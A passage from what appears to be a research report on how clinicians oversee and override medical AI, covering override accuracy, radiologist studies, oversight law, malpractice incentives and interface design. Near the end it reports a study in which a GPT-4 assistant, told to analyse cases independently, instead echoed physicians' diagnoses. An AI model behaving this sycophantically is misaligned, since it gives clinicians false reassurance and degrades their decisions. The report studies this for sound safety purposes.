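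The value of an override also depends on what it does. The physicians in the mock intensive-care ward said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. If a needless stop were as bad as an unsafe dose, their power to stop the machine would help only when more than about 26% of its recommendations were unsafe. If an unsafe dose were 20 times as bad as a needless stop, that power would help whenever more than about 2% were unsafe. A hospital can accept many needless stops if each takes only a few minutes and a phone call, so a power to pause and ask is easier to justify than a power to substitute one's own answer.

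### Teams compared with their better member

The broadest evidence on whether real reviewers meet this condition comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

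The human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to be inflated by luck. Results varied widely between experiments.

Much of the variation depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and equally accurate AIs for different tasks:

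| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The people identifying birds raised the AI's score from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors it made in every 100 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If so, better models will weaken the case for human review, because AI alone will outperform people alone on a growing share of tasks. The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, and models have improved a great deal since.

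Newer reviews of medical AI are more positive, mainly because they compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, rather than with AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that 76 of 87 such studies reported a benefit. Of 67 such studies of diagnosis, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. In the rest, a clinician who improved from 70% to 80% could have been using a model that would have scored 90% alone. Few of the studies followed patients' outcomes.

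Reviewers may be able to learn in which cases an AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn this. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better where participants found out whether decisions had been right, though the difference was tentative and came from comparing separate experiments. Triage nurses and surgeons often don't get this feedback.

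*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used routine hospital data to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality did not change, so there is no sign of serious harm, but mortality is too blunt a measure to show which explanation is right. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, at least one of these groups was using the override poorly.

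### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better model

Combining human and AI judgments by a vote or a formula can often produce better decisions than giving a person the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 2,100 written cases in which pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different errors. So the information needed for a better decision often exists, and accuracy must be lost when a person tries to combine it.

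In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read the same patients' X-rays in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

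The AI agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its c-statistic was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. Seeing the predictions brought radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

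The predictions helped when the AI was nearly certain that a finding was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Extra information cannot harm someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been misusing it. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for the way they revised their estimates:

log(new odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

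Odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. The weights *b* and *d* both equal 1 for someone who weighs both sources properly. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

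Underweighting the AI's prediction would only have wasted some of its benefit, because a radiologist who adjusts in the right direction but too little may leave a wrong decision in place but never makes a right one wrong. Agarwal and colleagues could explain the harm only by including a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

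Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist's own reading puts it at 50%, and the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual risk, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence becomes more confident, moving to about 59% with the estimated weights. But if the X-ray really shows strong signs of the finding, the AI should have detected them too. Its prediction of only 30% is therefore a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should probably have lowered their estimate.

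According to the fitted model, treating the two sources as independent led radiologists to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's prediction increased their average error by about four percentage points. In another 25%, the mistake only made them adjust too little, and their average error fell by more than nine points. In the remaining 52%, where they could have adjusted too much or too little, their average error rose by three points. Weighted by frequency, these effects cancel almost exactly, which is why a good AI appeared to make no difference.

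This result also helps explain how clinicians can under-use AI overall and still make errors by following it, as the experiments on wrong advice found. A radiologist who gives the AI's prediction a quarter of the weight it should get will still shift towards that prediction in cases where it adds no useful information.

The explanation is less certain than the basic finding. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and *b* rises to 0.53 in a version that assumes radiologists allow for the overlap, although that version fits the data much less well. The AI also dates from 2019. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people also underweighted an AI's advice, and its re-analysis of the radiologists' data finds suggestive signs of similar updating patterns.

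Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. The typical radiologist's treatment recommendations suggested that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies acting when the chance of disease exceeds one in three. For most patients, the best reader was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Even when a missed finding was assumed to be very harmful, the best arrangement involved a radiologist in only about half the cases. Hospitals normally give a radiologist the AI's prediction and the final say, but this was seldom the best arrangement. It would have been best much more often if radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own reading of the X-ray.

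### Green's case against relying on oversight

Poor overrides are a bigger problem if the promise of oversight was the reason for allowing the software in the first place. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
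2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably, and that their overrides often make decisions worse.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the algorithm's faults in place, while persuading the public and officials that someone is dealing with them.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The power to override can lead a hospital to adopt an unsafe tool, even where overrides improve accuracy. Suppose a triage model is right for only 700 of 1,000 patients. A nurse who corrects 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct recommendations raises the total to 750, but a quarter of patients still get the wrong level. If the hospital would have rejected the model without a nurse to check it, the hospital has adopted it because of a check that doesn't make it safe.

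Green wants institutions to take over much of the burden that these policies place on individuals. He does not conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review both. A hospital, for example, could test nurses with a triage tool before buying it, and refuse to buy it if the nurses cannot catch its dangerous errors.

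The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is too general to apply to every tool. People judging birds corrected most of their AI's errors, and the physicians in the mock ward would have stopped most of the AI's unsafe doses. Whether a nurse can oversee a particular triage tool depends on the nurse, the tool and how visible its mistakes are. That variation supports Green's demand for evidence in each case more than it supports pessimism about oversight in general. However, a tool that passes advance testing may become less accurate when the hospital's patients change.

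### Reasons to keep the override

One reason to let people overrule a model is that they know things it doesn't. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and Agarwal's radiologists improved when they read the clinical history. Green's evidence doesn't directly address this, because a poor reviewer can still have valuable information. But people may use that information less well once they see the AI's output. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that without AI, clinical history improved radiologists' judgements most in the cases where it was most valuable. When radiologists also saw the AI's prediction, this relationship reversed, and the history helped less in the cases where it was more valuable. A hospital might do better to record the nurse's observation and feed it into the model than to rely on the nurse to overrule the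 result.

Another reason to let a human override the algorithm is that someone must answer to the patient. A person who has waited six hours in an emergency department, or been passed over for a liver, can reasonably want an explanation from somebody with the authority to reconsider. This holds even if reconsidering doesn't improve average accuracy. However, it justifies naming a responsible person only if that person has the time, information and authority to change the decision. Otherwise, as Green fears, the patient has someone to blame, but people the patient never meets make the real choices. The designers who decided that a 6% risk means level 3, and the managers who bought the software, owe the patient more of an explanation than a nurse who had two minutes to use it.

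Overrides can also help find the model's errors, even when they are wrong more often than right. In the opening example, the nurse overrode 145 recommendations, and the model had been wrong about 60 of them, or 41%. It was wrong about 15% of cases overall, so the overridden cases were nearly three times as likely as the average case to contain an error. Suppose the department sends all 145 to a senior nurse who judges four in five correctly. The senior nurse upholds 48 of the good overrides and 17 of the bad ones, which brings the total to 881 correct levels. The first nurse's overrides did harm when they were final, but they are useful for choosing which cases get a second review. The gain depends on a senior nurse being available and not sharing the first nurse's misjudgements.

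The same records can show that a model's predictions are repeatedly wrong for one kind of patient, such as elderly people with vague symptoms. To find this pattern, the hospital has to log the reason for each override and find out what happened to the patient. It also has to check some cases that nobody overrode, because errors that both the staff and the model make don't appear in the log.

### What the law requires

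Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. It does not name organ allocation, but software for organ offers could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device.

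These duties do not yet apply because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Medical devices are among those products, so the date for a particular triage tool may depend on how regulators classify it. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Hospitals using AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

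Article 14 covers what reviewers can do but sets no test of whether their overrides improve decisions. A hospital could give its nurses training, authority and an override button, and still get 825 correct triage levels instead of 850. The technical standards that European bodies are still preparing could fill this gap by requiring providers to test people and systems together.

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software for clinicians depends partly on whether they can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exclusion.

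In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned of automation bias and reasoned that clinicians making time-critical decisions don't have time to properly review the basis for a recommendation. That reasoning could bring many emergency triage tools under regulation. The agency's January 2026 revision is more permissive in some respects, for example towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

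The exemption rests on much the same assumption that Green criticises. A nurse who can read the reasons for a recommendation may not read them, or may miss what they leave out. In another document, the FDA comes closer to asking for evidence. Strong and colleagues point out that one of the agency's guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices focuses on the performance of the human-AI team. However, these principles are guidance for developers and do not require proof that clinicians improve on the software.

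### The legal risk of disagreeing

Malpractice law may discourage the independence that these rules are meant to protect. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI had flagged. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. He warned that missing an abnormality the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

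More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, with serious harm to the patient. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan and what it had found. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from a company that sells radiology AI, gives the share of participants who held the radiologist liable:

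| Condition the radiologist missed | AI missed it too | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

In every version, the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist who rejects a false alarm harms nobody and has no lawsuit to fear, so disagreeing with the AI is legally risky only when the radiologist is mistaken. But radiologists have to decide whether to disagree before they know whether they are right.

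Suppose a radiologist doubts 100 of the AI's alerts for brain bleeds, and five of them are real. Dismissing all 100 spares 95 patients a needless follow-up but leaves five untreated. If all five sue and juries behave like the participants, the radiologist can expect to lose between three and four of the cases, compared with two or three if the AI had also missed the bleeds. Accepting every alert removes that risk, and the burden of the 95 extra examinations falls mostly on other people. The radiologist therefore has a personal reason to agree with the AI even when the evidence suggests it is wrong.

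The pressure can still lead to the right decision. Accepting the alerts is better for patients as a group if a missed bleed is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, which it may well be. For a slow-growing condition with a risky follow-up test, the same pressure would do harm. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. The fall in rejected blood clots that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed could reflect some of this caution as well as growing trust, since both would look the same in the records.

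Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real trials. The participants read short descriptions, and experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents. According to AZmed, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed dropped from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false. A hospital that tracks its AI's errors could therefore help defend doctors who overrule it.

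Blame also depended on how the radiologist worked. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up in which 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. Reading every scan twice would use up some of the time that hospitals buy AI to save.

Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that adopted it or the regulator. The researchers argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because the operator appears to be in control. This is close to Green's fourth point. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry adequate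 liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A complete shield would remove the pressure to agree with the AI but also weaken a clinician's reason to check it.

Participants in these experiments did not judge triage nurses or transplant surgeons, but similar incentives probably apply to both. If a nurse rates a patient as less urgent than the recommended level 2 and the patient deteriorates, a lawyer can use the record of that decision. Rating a patient as more urgent risks little except a longer queue. With kidney offers, the pressure may be to refuse, because a patient who never hears about a refused offer cannot sue over it. Some people feared such pressure when hospitals first saw the KDPI.

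## How should advice be presented so that people still weigh their own judgement?

Hospitals can choose what clinicians see on screen and when, even though they can't change malpractice law. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the usual remedies for over-reliance into designs that push people to consider the evidence themselves and designs that help them understand how reliable the system is.

Like an override, either kind of design can prevent some errors and cause others. If it raises accuracy by *g* points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the advice is right, it improves decisions overall only if:

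share of advice that is wrong > l / (g + l)

### Recording a judgement first

People who see the advice first may look mainly for facts that fit it. Writing down their own answer first gives them something to compare the advice with, but it can also make them reluctant to change their mind. Designers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt snap judgements.

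*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early test with AI advice, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, click to request it or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time if they had to take one of these steps first. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 57%, which implies that the steps lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. Even with the steps, people got only 27% of the questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

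*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a newer randomised experiment with a better result, although its participants were trainee teachers, not clinicians. The experiment assigned 240 students at a Chinese university to judge first, see the recommendation first or work without AI. They chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the recommendations were misleading. In those scenarios, students who judged first got 53.5% right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendations were good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

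In the test closest to clinical work, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They changed their answer in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

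Another design saves time by showing the advice only when it contradicts the person's first answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice less often than when they saw the AI's answer from the start, but they agreed with more of its mistakes. When a participant made the same mistake as the AI, no advice appeared.

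The table gives approximate changes in accuracy compared with showing the advice at once. For the radiologists, it covers only findings on which experts usually agree.

| Experiment | Advice wrong | Advice right | Design helps if the share of wrong advice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, any forcing step | +19 points | −5 points | above 21% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, judge first | +4 points | −2 points | above 33% |
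| Yan, judge first | +16 points | −1 point | above 6% |
| Kokje and colleagues, advice only on disagreement | −9 points | +2 points | below 15% |

These thresholds are uncertain. At the pessimistic end of Yan's confidence interval, judging first would lower accuracy by about 12 points when the advice was right, and the threshold would rise from 6% to about 43%. Going by the table, judging first still seems most useful with a mediocre tool and may do more harm than good with a very accurate one. A hospital may accept some loss of accuracy anyway, because it can use the first answers to check whether staff still form their own views.

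The veterinary radiologists took no longer on average when they made their own judgement first, although their times varied so much that the study could have missed a real delay. The drawback may instead be that people find this step annoying. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites evidence that the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones users find most frustrating.

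### A probability instead of an instruction

A nurse who reads "7% chance of intensive care" instead of "level 2" still has to decide how urgent that is.

The best test of this idea compared an instruction with a warning flag, not with a number. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians to read eight invented calls to a mental-health crisis line and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some saw a model's instruction, such as to call the police, while others saw only that the model had flagged a risk of violence. For some participants, the researchers had biased the model so that it suggested calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

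The biased instructions multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.82, while the biased flags had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). If clinicians would otherwise have called the police in 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to 65%, and one of 0.87 would lower it to 37%. Clinicians who saw the biased instructions called the police more often for Black and Muslim men, and those who saw the flags did not.

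The unbiased model also had less influence when it gave flags instead of instructions. Its instructions multiplied the odds by 2.74 and its flags by 1.57, which gives probabilities of 65% and 51% in the same example. If the unbiased model's advice was good, flags made clinicians less likely to follow good advice. Clinicians seemed to respond more to the unbiased flags than to the biased ones, but a rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that this difference is at the edge of statistical significance. The experiment therefore shows that flags have less influence than instructions, but it is only weak evidence that flags help people tell good advice from bad.

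### Showing uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain in two ways. A 6% risk of intensive care means that about six in 100 such patients will need it, so the outcome for any one patient is uncertain. The 6% is itself an estimate, which may be based on thousands of similar patients or only a handful. The screen could show this difference as a range, such as 5% to 7% in the first case and 1% to 25% in the second. When the range is wide, the nurse has more reason to rely on how the patient looks.

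The evidence for displaying an AI's confidence is mixed. Strong and colleagues list such displays among the features that influence whether clinicians' trust matches an AI's competence. In the meal experiment, adding a message that gave the AI's confidence whenever it was low did not significantly improve on an explanation alone. Kokje and colleagues let people request a score for how similar two faces were. People requested it for 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the AI, and the score didn't remove their doubt even when the AI was right.

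A confidence score can also look like a probability without being one. Fogliato and colleagues warned their radiologists that the AI's percentages might not match how often findings were present. Before showing "70%" to a nurse, a hospital should check that about 70 out of 100 patients with that score have the outcome. If the rate is different, the display will make careful users less accurate.

### Explanations that someone can check

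Suppose a triage tool recommends level 2 and shows the patient's oxygen reading of 71% as the reason. The nurse sees that the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger and takes the reading again. The explanation helped because it pointed to a fact the nurse could check. A chart showing that oxygen added three points to the risk and age added two would look just as convincing with a faulty reading as with a good one.

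Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that whether an explanation improves decisions depends on whether it lets people check the AI's answer. Most explanations make people trust the AI more, whether or not it is right. That can still raise accuracy if the AI is better than the person, but an explanation that allows a quick check can help people notice their own mistakes even when the AI is usually less accurate than they are.

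*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was correct. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That drop measures the harm done by the biased advice, not by the explanations, but it shows that the explanations failed to expose the bias.

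Medical imaging studies differ on whether explanations improve accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the further gain was not significant (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*). *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes work by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate when the AI also highlighted the areas of the X-ray that influenced it. This result is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, because a radiologist can check a highlighted area for a lesion.

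*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation doesn't have to let people verify the answer. A note that a model is unreliable doesn't let a nurse verify its prediction for a particular patient, but it can lead the nurse to give more weight to what only the nurse can see. Explanations can therefore help by exposing an error or by showing when one is likely.

Leaving out the reasons for advice can lead people to rely on it too little. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without giving reasons. It recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomised trial the alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Hildt suspects that the lack of explanation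 contributed. Frequent false alarms may have contributed too, and no study has investigated the dispatchers' reasons.

### Cut-offs and labels

When a display marks only findings above a cut-off, two findings with nearly the same risk can look very different on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues measured the effect of this by comparing findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off at which the AI displayed a red triangle. Radiologists could see the AI's percentage in both cases, so the triangle added almost no information.

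Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the cut-off than one just below it. The difference was 11 points among those who judged first. The triangle can't have caused most of that difference, because they had already answered and changed only about 4% of their answers on flagged findings. Findings just above the cut-off were probably also easier to see. Allowing for this, the triangle itself raised the first group's chance of reporting a finding by perhaps 13 to 17 points. It had little effect on findings that needed urgent care, possibly because radiologists examined those more carefully.

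A plain scale without colours or labels avoids creating such jumps. Where a threshold has consequences, as a KDPI of 85% does for patients' consent, the screen can show the rule next to the number without calling the kidney "high risk". However, a plain scale is easier to overlook than a red triangle, so a hospital may still want an alarm for dangers that need a response within minutes.

### Telling users where the model fails

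*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports how the wording of a warning affected 175 students who classified invented tissue samples with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, the students made the following share of errors:

| What they read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
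| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

The only significant difference was between the first and last groups, in the second half of the trials with AI. The warning did not lead students to reject correct advice, but the samples with correct advice were so easy that almost everyone classified them correctly. In another of the experiments, people who read a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

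An overall error rate left out the most useful fact, which was that the AI misjudged every sample in which 40% of the cells were dark and no others. Students who read nothing about its accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed its mistakes more than anyone else. A warning that named the kind of sample the AI misread would probably have helped more, although the researchers did not test one. Users soon stop noticing a general disclaimer that appears on every screen. The equivalent warning for a triage tool would be a note that it underestimates risk in elderly patients with vague symptoms, shown only when such a patient arrives.

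### Test cases with known answers

When a model is rarely wrong, a hospital can't easily find out whether its staff would notice an error. The hospital can test them with cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags.

Kokje and colleagues included similar items in their experiment, such as a man's face and a woman's face that the AI labelled a match. They used these items only to exclude inattentive participants, so their results don't show whether such checks keep people alert.

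A hospital can test whether nurses catch wrong advice, without putting real patients at risk, by placing old cases with altered advice in a separate practice queue. Some of the cases should carry correct advice, or staff may learn to reject everything in the queue. One nurse's score will be imprecise. If a nurse catches 12 errors out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Using 400 cases spread across a department would narrow that range to between 55% and 65%, assuming the nurses are similar. This would take more of the nurses' time, but it would be precise enough to show whether the department as a whole is becoming less watchful.

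### Assistants that agree with the user

Conversational assistants pose extra problems because their wording conveys confidence and their answers can change with what the user says. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording on 404 people who answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The reader's expertise also matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations, including some written by a language model, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

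*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the order of advice with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the assistant's analysis of a written case before answering. Others answered first and pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and the assistant then compared their view with its own. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the assistant and 82% afterwards, though part of that rise may come from taking a second look. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first took about 90 seconds longer per case.

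The assistant's analysis was not independent of the physician's, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases where it had those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where it had not seen any answers. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The physicians' answers may therefore have anchored the assistant, much as its answers can anchor physicians.

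Suppose a physician is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and a model about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time, and the model contradicts 80% of the physician's mistakes. Now suppose the model is given the physician's answer and repeats it in half of all cases. When they agree, they are right only 78% of the time, and the model contradicts only 40% of the physician's mistakes. The physician will feel reassured more often and with less reason. This also happens if the physician sees the model's answer first and repeats it half the time.

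The clinician and the model therefore each have to reach an answer without seeing the other's, and the software should compare the two only afterwards. Telling the model to ignore the clinician's view failed in the trial, so it is safer to run the model in a separate session that contains only the patient's data. The model's original answer should stay on the screen during any later discussion, so that the clinician can see whether the model changed its position because of new evidence or only because the clinician insisted. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* suggests that fixed answers can work well. Clinicians who saw fixed AI suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without AI, and the suggestions rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model alone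 scored 77.1%, so many clinicians were still rejecting good advice.

AI companies have written similar aims into the rules for their models. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should also avoid flattery, convey its confidence accurately and support people's independent thinking. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty where it matters and should not change position merely to agree with the user. Both companies have tested some models for sycophancy, but such tests measure what a model writes, not how well a clinician decides after reading it. None of the clinical trials described here tested a model against either document.

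### A kidney offer at 3 a.m.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a surgeon must make a final decision on whether to accept a kidney with a KDPI of 84% for a 58-year-old who has been on dialysis for three years.

1. The screen shows the donor's history, test results and biopsy, and the patient's current condition. It shows no forecasts yet.
2. The surgeon enters "refuse", and gives as the reason that a better kidney should arrive within six months.
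3. The forecasts appear, with no recommendation. Half of similar patients waited at least 14 months for an offer with a KDPI below 50%. Of 100 similar patients, about nine would die within a year if they kept waiting and about five if they accepted a kidney like this one. Each figure has a range, and no colour changes at 85%.
4. The screen lists only the gaps that matter for this offer. The KDPI already counts the donor's hypertension but leaves out the biopsy, and the waiting-time forecast ignores the priority this patient has as a past kidney donor.
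5. The software puts the surgeon's six months beside the forecast's 14 and asks what might explain the difference. Past donors get priority, so the surgeon may have a good answer.
6. The surgeon makes the final decision, and the software stores both answers.

The surgeon has time for this, with at least half an hour to reply. But surgeons refuse so many offers that they can't repeat it for each one, so it should appear only when a patient is near the top of the list and a final answer is due.

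| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Judge first | Experiments on other tasks, with mixed results when the AI is accurate |
| Forecasts without a recommendation | Adam and colleagues for weaker influence; McCulloh and colleagues found that forecasts increased agreement, but did not test misleading ones |
| No colour change at 85% | Fogliato and colleagues, and some evidence from the KDPI itself |
| Risks of both accepting and refusing | Inference |
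| Gaps relevant to this offer | Inference, with some support from the students' experiment |
| Asking about the difference | Inference |

### A patient at the triage desk

A nurse has much less time, so the software should interrupt less. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention goes straight to treatment without any prompt. For everyone else:

1. The nurse enters a level, as now.
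2. The software calculates the patient's risk without using that level, and stays silent if the two are consistent.
3. If they conflict, it shows the risk and one fact to check, such as "7% chance of intensive care; oxygen 91%, please repeat".
4. The nurse checks, then keeps or changes the level.

Evidence from other tasks supports showing the nurse a risk instead of a triage level, and asking the nurse to judge first. The idea of asking the nurse to repeat a measurement is inferred from Fok and Weld's argument. Showing nothing when the software agrees with the nurse is based on the face-matching experiment, where it reduced interruptions but missed mistakes that the person and the software both made. A department that adopts this practice should therefore also review a random sample of the patients about whom the nurse and the software agreed.

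## Which cases should go to a person, and will that person still be able to judge them?

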